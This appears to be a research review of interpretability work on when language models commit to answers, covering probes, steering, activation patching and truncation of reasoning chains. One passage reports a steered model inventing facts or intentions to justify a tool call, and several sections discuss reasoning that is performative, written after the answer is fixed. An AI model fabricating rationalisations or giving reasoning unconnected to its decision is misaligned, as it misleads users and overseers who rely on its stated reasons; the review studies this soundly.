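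The prompt again gives a lot away, because it lists the available tools, and sometimes the list is empty or contains nothing relevant.

Probes performed worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning than before it began, but they were nearly perfect by the end. The researchers think reasoning may introduce doubt. The dip could instead occur just because the decision is harder to read from varied text. The probes before the reasoning always read the same kind of token, while the 5% mark falls on a different word in each response.

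For steering, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for "call" and "no call" just before the reasoning. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they added it while the model read the prompt as well as while it wrote. At the strongest setting, they got these flip rates from 100 examples per direction:

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Call to no call | No call to call |
|---|---|---|---|
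| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the original vector's direction. However, that original vector still acted on the reasoning and the final decision, so this experiment can't separate an early commitment from later effects either.

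The comparison with reasoning switched off is more informative. The push flipped fewer decisions without reasoning in all four comparisons, which suggests that part of its effect passes through the reasoning. If it worked only by reversing a decision the model had already made, it should have flipped about as many either way. With reasoning on, the push also acts on hundreds more tokens, and its effect may build up as the model reads its own altered text.

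In the altered text, the model often defended the new decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the responses, and they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3 had switched to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, it had invented facts or intentions to support the call. This shows that a model can rationalise a decision it is pushed towards, but not that it does so in its ordinary reasoning.

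### Forecasts with an empty space for reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that forecasts "are largely fixed before reasoning begins". They studied language models trained to answer open questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with news articles in the prompt.

The probes predict whether the forecast will turn out to be correct, not what the forecast will be. They reached an AUC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, and the chosen probe, which read activations late in the reasoning, scored about the same (0.756). The early signal may mostly reflect how hard the question is. When the articles mentioned the right answer, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 86 to 94% of the time, compared with roughly 30% when they didn't. A probe could detect that a question is easy even if the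 activation contains no answer.

The claim about fixed forecasts comes from a separate test, in which the researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once. On 67% of questions in the main test set, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. The match rates were 64% and 56% in two sets from a different news source. The model's stated confidence also barely changed, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between the two conditions.

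Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Reasoning mostly made the model more certain of the answer it already favored.

With a 67% match, a third of the questions still got a different answer. Some of these differences may be chance, because the models' answers to the same prompt vary. Depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, 30 to 66% of the smaller model's reasoned answers matched its own most common answer. If the larger model's answers vary as much, 67% is a high rate of agreement, but that much variation would also mean its answers were not fixed in advance.

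Agreement between the early and reasoned answers doesn't show that the model used the early one either. If an article names the likely court, the model can find the name straight away or after several paragraphs of reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues didn't change any activations in these experiments, so they didn't test whether the reasoned answer depended on an earlier one.

### Sums that the model works out on the page

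The clearest contrary evidence comes from multi-step arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Following worked examples, the models copied the equations, wrote "B = 5", substituted it into the first equation and finished with "A = 6". The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and token position to predict the variable's value.

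Their conclusion changed between versions of the paper. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, reported that models solve one-step parts like B before the reasoning and harder parts during it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that the model solves both during the reasoning. These are the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning begins:

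| Value | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, an unneeded value in a longer problem | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The main reason is probably that the 2026 version tested the probes more strictly, with no calculation appearing in both the training and test problems. There are only 110 ways to add or subtract two single digits and get a single-digit result. A set of 10,000 training problems could include each of them many times, so a probe could memorise the answers, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes memorised random labels. Under the stricter test, the probes recovered A and B perfectly once the reasoning had begun.

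The earlier version concluded that the model calculates everything first and then uses only what the answer requires. With the stricter probes, Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may not calculate the unneeded value at all.

The patching results also need careful interpretation, because they depended on whether the model wrote its own reasoning. In the earlier version, the researchers replaced activations at the end of the equation for B with those from a donor problem in which B had a different value. Qwen2.5-7B gave the donor problem's final answer in all 2,000 problems when it then wrote its own reasoning, but never when the researchers supplied the original problem's reasoning instead.

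The first result can be explained without the model having computed B early. The patched positions probably included the digit that differed between the two problems. The model would then have copied the donor's digit into its reasoning and calculated B from there. The second result shows that the written steps override whatever the patch put into the problem statement.

The 2026 experiments patched many more positions and layers, but always held the written reasoning fixed. Under those conditions, changing the activations in the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while changing those in the reasoning had a strong effect. Patching the original "2 + 3" had almost no effect even on the model's next step, "B = 5", although the effect was somewhat stronger in other model families.

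Edits before the reasoning always changed the answer in the earlier experiment, when the model was free to write. The two experiments together show that these edits change the answer by changing the text the model writes. Kudo and colleagues call the reasoning faithful in the sense that the final answer depends on what the model has written. They leave open whether earlier states determine what it writes.

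### Deciding whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a yes/no decision that also appears late. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether an assistant should intervene or stay silent. It can do this with or without written reasoning.

Without reasoning, the untrained model intervened at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it intervened at 23.2% of them, so its decision must have differed in at least three-quarters of these cases. Reasoning also raised the share of necessary interventions that the model missed from 2.6% to 57.9%.

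Mendi and Bent report that when the model reasons, probes can decode its decision only once the reasoning is under way. When they trained a version to give the decision directly, probes could already decode it at the prompt.

They warn that probes can mislead in this setting. Intervening is right only about 13% of the time, so a probe that always predicts "stay silent" could look accurate. Probes near the end of the reasoning may only detect a decision the model has already stated. Removing the reasoning is also a problem because it can switch the model into a different way of operating. The same concern applies to forced forecasts, where the empty reasoning section may change how the model answers as well as how long it thinks.

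### Why the studies reach different answers

Task difficulty explains part of the difference. A model can often judge whether an action is acceptable in one forward pass, but it may need several to solve a chain of equations. The important factor is whether the particular model can do the task without writing. Dalton's models solved nearly all of their sums without written working, so arithmetic doesn't always require it.

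The probes in these studies also predict different things. A yes/no probe can succeed by detecting something general, such as whether a sentence seems implausible or whether a request fits one of the tools. That kind of general information helps much less with the task Kudo and colleagues gave their probes, which had to identify one of ten digits on calculations they hadn't seen before.

An AUC close to 1, as on the anachronism questions, means that the answer rarely varies from one sample of reasoning to the next. Suppose a model answers "yes" 95% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. The activation before the reasoning is identical whenever the model is given the same prompt, so a probe can't predict which sample of reasoning will follow. At best, it can separate the two groups of questions, which gives an AUC of 0.95.

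But a model can reach the same answer every time and still work it out during the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues' models solved their equations almost perfectly, so the prompt nearly always determined the answer, even though the models computed it in the reasoning. A probe on yes/no questions could succeed for the same reason, by predicting from the prompt the answer that reliable reasoning will reach.

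The effect of training a model to reason is less clear. Steering had only a weak effect on GPT-OSS, which suggests that such training makes the written steps matter more, but Esakkiraja and colleagues found early signals and frequent flips in two other reasoning models. These studies used different tasks, architectures and steering methods. Mendi and Bent made a closer comparison, using two versions of a model that started from the same weights. The decision appeared later in the version that reasoned. But only the direct version was trained on labelled examples of when to intervene, which could also have made its decision easier to read from the prompt.

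## At which reasoning step does the answer stop changing?

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the answer becomes fixed somewhere between the first sentence and the last. Researchers can look for that point without using the model's activations. The model generates each token based on the text before it, so they can cut the reasoning short, alter it, or have the model rewrite part of it, and see whether the final answer changes.

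### Cutting, corrupting and resampling

To cut the reasoning short, a researcher splits it into n sentences, keeps the first i, and makes the model answer immediately:

Xᵢ = prompt + first i sentences + end-of-reasoning marker + "Therefore, the final answer is"

The response is the forced answer Aᵢ. X₀ contains no reasoning and Xₙ contains all of it. In this invented example, the model's final answer is 18, which is correct, and pᵢ is its confidence in each forced answer:

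| Sentences kept (i) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Different rules pick different steps from this table:

- At step 3, the forced answer is correct for the first time. *Drop the Act* (2026) classes the steps after the correct answer becomes extractable as "performative".
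- From step 6, the answer no longer changes. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, look for the last switch, max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁}, which here comes between steps 5 and 6. Dalton's rule, the earliest point from which the answer stays correct, also gives step 6.
- At step 7, confidence rises most. This is the commitment boundary as Scalena and colleagues define it, the step i* that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

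A corruption test changes part of the reasoning, such as its numbers, before forcing an answer. It measures how often the original answer survives:

survival rate = runs that still give the original answer / all runs

In resampling, the researcher lets the model continue freely from a chosen sentence many times and compares the final answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence S by comparing continuations that include it with continuations in which the model writes something different in its place:

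importance(S) = Σ P(a | S replaced) × log [P(a | S replaced) / P(a | S kept)]

The sum runs over all final answers a. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A quick estimate gives 20, but the correct answer is 19. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations that keep S and in 50% of those that replace it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. A sentence scores 0 if replacing it doesn't change how often the model gives each answer.

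### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied truncation to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. They used competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2025, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes assigned fairly high confidence to a wrong answer and then revised it. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, reasoning that included such an answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 when the model went straight to its final answer.

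Every chain has a largest gain in confidence, even if confidence rises almost evenly from start to finish, so finding one doesn't show that the model committed suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, however, there is good evidence of a sudden change. In 3,119 chains, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9). Small random variations around a steady rise would normally make the two much closer. Confidence also tended to be near either its starting level or its final level.

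The paper defines confidence in two ways, so it isn't entirely clear which probability jumps. In the main text, confidence is the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely, but an appendix treats it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. Under the first definition, the largest gain could be a rise in the probability of a wrong answer. That can't have happened in the AIME chains that Scalena and colleagues used for their corruption test, because cutting those chains at the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

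The positions also describe only some of the models' reasoning. Scalena and colleagues left out problems the model could solve without reasoning, as well as chains in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped chains in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final one, because their confidence measure could not distinguish the two. This affected about 9% of chains overall but 57% of Gemma 4's chains on AIME.

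### Changing the numbers

For the corruption test, Scalena and colleagues changed a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME reasoning by between 1 and 5. In one condition, they cut the chain at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary:

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
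|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the conditions differ in more than where the numbers were changed. The model can still use the intact reasoning before the boundary when the numbers after it are wrong, but has no later text to help it recover when the earlier numbers are wrong. A closer comparison would corrupt the early part and let the model continue, since it might correct the mistake.

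The boundary sentence may also state the answer. If it ends "so x = 70", a forced answer can copy the 70, and changing that number to 73 will change what the model copies. The largest gain in confidence would then mark where the model writes down its answer, which could come after it has worked the answer out. Researchers could check this by comparing the boundary with the first sentence that contains the answer.

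Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal" and say it has little to no effect on the final answer. But changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. The answer can therefore still depend on this text, including mistakes in it, even if the text the model would normally write doesn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues also warn against concluding that these steps are useless, since the steps may affect later turns of a conversation or the model's confidence.

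### How closely a probe finds the boundary

Finding the boundary by truncation takes a forced answer after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict from activations whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final guess. Each probe combined the activations at the ends of several recent sentences, and it fired when it predicted "final guess" twice in a row. These are the results on MATH-500, the benchmark used for training:

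| Model | Fires exactly at the boundary | Fires early | Never fires | Median delay (share of the reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 | 15% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 2% | 0% | 19% |

On the other benchmarks, exact hits ranged from 0 to 25%, early firing from 0 to 21%, and the median delay from 3 to 47%.

The paper also reports detection rates above 90% in most settings and defines detection as firing within two steps of the boundary. But detection, early firing and misses add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for late firing, and the median delays show that late firing was common. "Detected" therefore seems to mean that the probe fired at some point after the boundary. The probes can usually indicate that the model is past the boundary, but they rarely identify the boundary sentence itself.

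That is often enough to save tokens. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" prediction saved 39% of the reasoning and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early cut accuracy from 97% to 86%. Scalena and colleagues trained the probes on labels from the same forced answers that define the boundary, so the probes' success isn't independent evidence for it.

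### The final answer or the next word

A probe that seems to detect the final answer may instead be detecting what the model is about to write. A model comparing four options will name several of them, and the activation just before each name must help produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

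They used a synthetic task called DecisionDepth, in which the model applies rules to select one of several candidates. They read the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, keeping only responses in which the right one had not yet appeared and the final answer was correct. With K candidates, the measure is:

emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

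The next-mention baseline uses K−1 because the next mention is always a wrong candidate. K varied between problems, so each baseline is an average. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe correctly predicted the next mention 96.6% of the time (baseline 23.4%) but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (baseline 18.6%). After subtracting the baselines, the gap between the two was about 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.58.

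Accuracy on the final answer also depended on how soon the model would write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first mentioned the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who took the first strong signal as the decision would have placed the decision just before the model wrote the answer.

The low accuracy on the final answer could mean that the probe was too weak to detect it. To check, Han and colleagues added a representation of the right candidate to the activations. When they added it at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%, so the probe could detect that signal. But a model might represent its final answer in some other form.

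The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with reasoning mode on and a probe that could read all the reasoning so far. At one layer, the probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next mention. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe already beat its baseline by 40 points. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell which of them caused the reversal. An attempt to separate the effects of model and task failed because the next-mention probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth.

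Han and colleagues also tried to test what these signals cause by steering layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B along the probe's gradient. They first checked the method at the position where the model writes its answer, but steering towards another candidate there changed none of 400 answers. Because steering failed even where it was most likely to work, they drew no causal conclusion from it.

They then replaced the entire layer 20 activation before one wrong candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same response. The model wrote the other name 70% of the time, versus 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit.

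The swap therefore controlled the next name but barely affected the answer. We would expect this if the activation mainly held the word the model was about to write. But Han and colleagues, who describe the swap as exploratory, ran it only after seeing the steering fail and did not decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change. The swap's control over the next name is also unsurprising, because the activation before a name has to help produce that name.

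### Easy questions and hard ones

Datta and colleagues also included questions on which reasoning did not help. They report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

They ignored brief changes by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for several steps. Under that rule, the share of questions on which the answer changed varied greatly by task:

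| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer changes at least once |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% |
| Multiple choice | 33% |
| Writing a search query | 37% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 77% |

The 760-token figure roughly matches an unweighted average of the four task averages, which seem to leave out chains in which the answer never changed. If so, about a dozen tool-choice chains count as much as several hundred mathematics chains.

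On the harder problems of AIME 2026, the answer changed in 73% of chains, and only 16% of the tokens came after the last change (33% if brief changes are ignored). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed in 39% of chains, although the model was right only 5% of the time. An answer that stays the same can be a mistake that the reasoning fails to correct.

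Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to stop the reasoning once the answer was stable. Saving about 500 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 2%. They report a loss of roughly 4% on mathematics when saving 1,000 tokens, but their detailed results for the same general-purpose probe show a 19% loss when saving 1,048.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted each model's final answer during its reasoning, using forced answers and an attention probe, which combines activations from many tokens. They also used another language model to check whether the written reasoning had indicated an answer yet. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answers can predict the final answer well before this second model finds one in the text.

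On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast using the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improve. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

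If both methods end at about the same accuracy, this average is roughly the gap between them at the start. So 0.417 mostly reflects how well the probe did before the model had written much. Clues in the question could explain some of that early success, as with probes read before any reasoning. The reader's low early accuracy may also be partly built into its task, since no answer had appeared yet.

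Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than task difficulty. The disagreement may arise because they dropped questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easy ones.

The studies also differ on whether visible doubt is genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, Boppana and colleagues found 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step when the probe was confident throughout, and 0.045 in other answers. That is about a twofold difference, much smaller than implied by the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the commitment boundary, so these words alone don't show that the answer is still open.

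### What the model would have written next

A forced answer can differ from the one the model would have produced if it had continued, as with the sums that Dalton interrupted partway. The request may also make the model output a guess that it would have revised.

Bogdan and colleagues compared forced answers with resampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each of ten mathematics problems, and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered most when measured by forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, mattered most when measured by resampling.

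Both results make sense if a plan makes the later calculation almost inevitable. The forced answer changes when the calculation produces a number, but the range of likely outcomes changes earlier, when the model chooses the plan. The study covered only 20 chains, from problems the model solved 25 to 75% of the time. Such problems help find sentences that change the outcome, but they don't show how often those sentences occur in ordinary reasoning.

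Resampling can also miss an important idea if the model writes it again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore counts how many times a researcher has to remove an idea before it stops coming back, and measures the effect on the answer when the idea is absent from the whole chain.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's responses at individual tokens. At each position t, they tried the likely next tokens w and averaged the final answers that followed:

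oₜ = Σ P(w | text so far) × (distribution of final answers after w)

They then measured how far oₜ had moved from its starting value and compared statistical models with and without a sudden change. They accepted a change only when the evidence favoured at least one change over none by a factor of more than 9. Unlike the search for the largest gain in confidence, this test can find that a response has no sudden change.

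In one response to a factual question, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. From there, the answers converged on Mia Sara, which was wrong. Bigelow and colleagues found such changes in many responses, sometimes at a token as minor as a punctuation mark.

Resampling also gives a direct test of when an answer has stopped changing. Bogdan and colleagues treat a chain as having converged once more than 98% of continuations give the same answer. The main obstacle is the compute required. Their chains averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 14,400 runs per chain, many of them thousands of tokens long. Truncation needs only about 145 short forced answers per chain.

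## What must be shown before a place is called the decision point?

Editing a model's activations gives better evidence of what the model uses than reading them does, but edits can also mislead. Some edits change the output through a mechanism the unedited model never uses, and others have no effect even at a place the model depends on.

### States that no prompt would produce

A patched activation comes from a real prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces both it and the recipient run's other activations. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied how models sum up film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". They replaced the activations at the adjective and the verb with those from a donor review that expressed the opposite opinion. At layers 14 and 15 of Pythia-410m, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire review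 did, so the patched run favoured the donor's verdict more strongly than the donor run itself.

None of the other six models in this comparison had an effect above 100%. Such an effect means that the edited network does something neither prompt makes it do, so it is not especially strong evidence.

An unnatural state can still improve a model's output. *MoRFI* (2026) steered one version of a model to undo a shift in its internal features relative to a reference version. The best edits pushed the features well past their reference levels, yet improved results on a held-out test set by an average of 21.2%. The paper suggests that later layers may correct imprecise edits by turning many different states into similar outputs. If so, an edit can succeed without producing a state that the unedited model would reach.

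### Dormant pathways

Editing a single direction can open a route that normally carries no signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that turns its input x into three numbers and then combines them:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

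Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. We patch only the component along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches the donor's, but only because the patch changed the second number, which is 0 for every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using the John and Mary sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it makes the output change as intended. They applied it to a feed-forward block in layer 8, looking for a direction that encodes which name came first. This table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would leave the two names level:

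| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The block's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Patching only the part removed in the last row had no effect, but removing it from the direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. The two prompts differed along that part, while the rest of the direction influenced the output.

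Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that a direction both sides accept as genuine also fails the test in the last row. In the tiny network, swapping the third number changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But if we first remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the same swap gives only 1.8. They also point out that the DAS direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, and consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the change in preference, because several components often share a signal and changing just one may not flip the answer.

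Wu and colleagues are right that a large drop in this test doesn't prove that a pathway was dormant. In GPT-2, the better evidence is that patching the whole activation had no useful effect, even though it transferred every difference between the prompts' activations at that place. But this comparison doesn't catch every case, since in the tiny network, patching the whole state and patching the misleading direction both give 5.

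Wu and colleagues would also treat a well-supported dormant pathway as an interesting discovery about the network. That is reasonable, but a pathway the unedited model doesn't use can't be where its output is decided.

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and region of the text in six small models. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire prompt.

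Some of the differences were large, however. At the verb of the film review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation had 9% of the full effect, while patching the DAS direction had 86%. Nearly all of the DAS direction's effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values, so the edit seems to have worked mainly by changing what later positions attended to. Such differences were largely due to the training objective. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to make the donor's answer as likely as possible.

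### Self-repair and backup routes

An edit that doesn't change the output is hard to interpret, because later layers may have undone it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might encourage backups. So if a model gives the same answer with a layer disabled, that is only weak evidence that the intact model didn't use that layer.

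In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report a steering experiment that may show the same kind of repair. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy a story was after each sentence, and tried to change the rating by adding the weights of a "happiness" probe to the activations at layer 8. Probes detected the change at that layer, but it faded within a few layers and the rating did not change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect reached the output.

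Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but other explanations are possible. The added vector may have stayed in the residual stream while the later probes, which have different weights, stopped detecting it. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one at the same strength. Steering a single layer did work when they used the difference between average activations instead of the probe's weights, so the model may make little use of the probe's direction. To establish self-repair, they would have to show that later layers write something that cancels the edit.

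The effects of some edits persist or grow. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering turned the last token's activation by about 12° at the steered layer, and the difference grew to more than 40° by the final layer. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a rough draft over many steps, largely corrected edits made at layer 6, except for the most extreme ones.

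A model may also have two routes that can each produce the output alone. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, the rhyme word and the line break were two such routes in Gemma-3-27B. A researcher who blocked only one at a time could have concluded that neither mattered. Testing every pair takes much more compute than testing each address alone, because 32 layers and 20 token positions give 640 addresses but 204,480 pairs.

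Tanyel and Ayvaz searched for such cases by patching each region together with one other region in the same layer. Where the second region helped, it typically added only 0.2% of the full effect, so hidden pairs were not a major problem in the tasks they tested. They did not test pairs in different layers or groups of three.

### What a study has to show

A claim about a decision point has to state the output and what the model could have produced instead. Otherwise, researchers may confuse choosing an option with choosing its letter, or choosing a rhyme family with choosing a particular word. They should also pick donor and recipient prompts for which rival explanations predict different outputs, as Variengien and Winsor did with their pairs of stories.

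Replacing the activation at the proposed place with one from a run on another input, the donor, should make the output follow the donor. This test rules out information that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use. It also rules out edits that only damage the model, because damage rarely produces the donor's answer. Researchers who patch a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole activation has no effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend not treating the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

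The same patch should fail at earlier layers of the same position. Without this check, a researcher could find that a patch works at layer 17 and conclude that the answer was formed there, when the patch would have worked just as well at layer 5. A failure at an earlier layer shows only that the position didn't yet control the output. The answer may already have been there in a form that later layers would overwrite or outweigh, as may have happened when Batson patched layer 20 of Qwen.

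At about the same depth, the positions that supplied the information should lose their influence on the answer. If changing the original words' activations beyond that depth still changes the answer, the model is still using them and the answer isn't settled. For a step in written reasoning, the equivalent test is to resample the text after that step and check that the final answer stays the same.

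Experiments need controls to show that an edit's direction and position matter, not just its size. A fair set of controls includes an edit of the same size in a random direction, and the real edit repeated at a position that should be irrelevant.

Comparing layers also requires interventions of comparable strength. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) steered a model towards mentioning owls at each of its 28 layers, keeping the push at the same fraction of each layer's typical activation length. In one comparison, that length was 410.8 at one layer and 285.2 at the other. A fixed push of 150 would have been 37% of the first length but 53% of the second, so the layers could have responded differently just because the second push was relatively larger.

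Researchers also need to test the place on inputs they did not use to find it. Suppose patching flips 5% of answers at random, whichever address is patched. If we test 280 addresses on 20 prompts each and treat the results as independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one address will flip four or more answers. Its flip rate of 20% or more would look like a discovery, but would probably fall to about 5% on new prompts.

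Finally, the location itself needs an uncertainty estimate. One way to get it is to resample the prompts many times, reapply the whole selection rule each time, and report how often it selects each layer. An interval around the effect at the selected layer doesn't measure this uncertainty, because it treats the choice of layer as fixed.

Accounting for the choice of layer can change a conclusion. An earlier study reported that a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, on a scale where patching the whole layer always scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, but their 95% interval, which accounted for the choice of layer, ran from 85.0% to 137.4%. The direction may therefore have been no more effective than the whole layer.

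### Reading a table of results

Here is how these requirements apply to an invented dataset. A 24-layer model reads three people's ages and a question. The recipient prompt is "Anna is 62, Ben is 47 and Cara is 20. Who is the youngest?", and the donor prompt is "Dev is 45, Eve is 58 and Finn is 31. Who is the oldest?" Copying the donor's activation at the last position could lead to four informative answers:

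- "Cara" means that the patch had no effect on the answer.
- "Anna" means that it carried over the donor's question.
- "Ben" means that it carried over the place of the donor's answer, which was second in the list.
- "Eve" means that it carried over the donor's answer.

We test 400 new pairs of this kind, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. The probe predicts whether the model will name the first, second or third person. A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt gets this right 45% of the time. The last column shows how often the answer changes when we instead replace the activations of the three ages with those from a prompt in which somebody else is the youngest:

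| After layer | Probe accuracy | "Cara" | "Anna" | "Eve" | Answer changes with the ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 71% | 98% | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| 14 | 78% | 11% | 86% | 1% | 95% |
| 17 | 92% | 6% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 24 (final) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The remaining 0 to 2% of answers are "Ben" or something else. As a control, we make the same swap at the word "and", which produces "Eve" in at most 1% of cases at any layer.

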